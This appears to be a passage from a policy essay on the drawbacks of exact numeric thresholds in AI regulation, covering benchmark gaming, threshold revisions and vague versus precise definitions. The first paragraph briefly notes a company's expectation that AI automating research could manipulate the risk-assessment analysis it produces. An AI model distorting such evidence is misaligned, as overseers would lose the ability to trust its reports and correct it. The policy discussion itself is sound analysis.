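Once a measure has consequences, people try to influence it. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for conversation, submitted it to a public ranking, and released a different version. A company subject to the security rule might attribute faster progress to new staff or more chips instead of AI. AI systems may also distort the evidence. Anthropic expects that by the time AI can automate research, it may be producing much of the analysis behind risk assessments and may be able to manipulate that analysis.

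Exact numbers can also make people too confident. Mythos 5.1 beat Opus 5 by 1.25 points on Anthropic's index, but the confidence interval for its score was almost 11 points wide. The 9% in the worked example looks precise, but it comes entirely from guesses about costs. Officials should see how the answer changes with other reasonable guesses, such as the critic's.

People may also settle on a definition before they understand the technology well enough to choose a good one, a problem that the Institute for Law & AI connects with the *Collingridge dilemma*. Frequent revision reduces this risk, and Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy in less than three years. But a company that can revise a threshold can also do so to avoid crossing it. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people make them. It now covers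 AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company says its models may provide significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic says the new threshold tracks the danger better. That may be true, but the change would be easier to trust if someone outside the company had approved it.

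A precise definition can also lose what made the vague term useful. "Before takeoff" suggested acting before AI became dangerous in *any* way that people could not reverse. A rule based on research speed would miss a model that was no help with research but could break widely used encryption, even though that model would be just as tempting to steal. Adding a second trigger for hacking would cover that model, but not dangers that nobody had foreseen.

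Vivid descriptions can also help readers judge a claim in a way that exact criteria can't. Planned Obsolescence says that phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" make people lose interest, and that different people read them in very different ways. Cotra's scenario of machines carrying on for centuries after a plague leaves some details open, but readers can tell at once whether they believe it.

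A government can keep some of this by writing the purpose into the rule alongside the number. In the security example, officials would have to act when the estimate reached 2.1, but could act earlier if they published their reasons for thinking a model had become too dangerous to lose.
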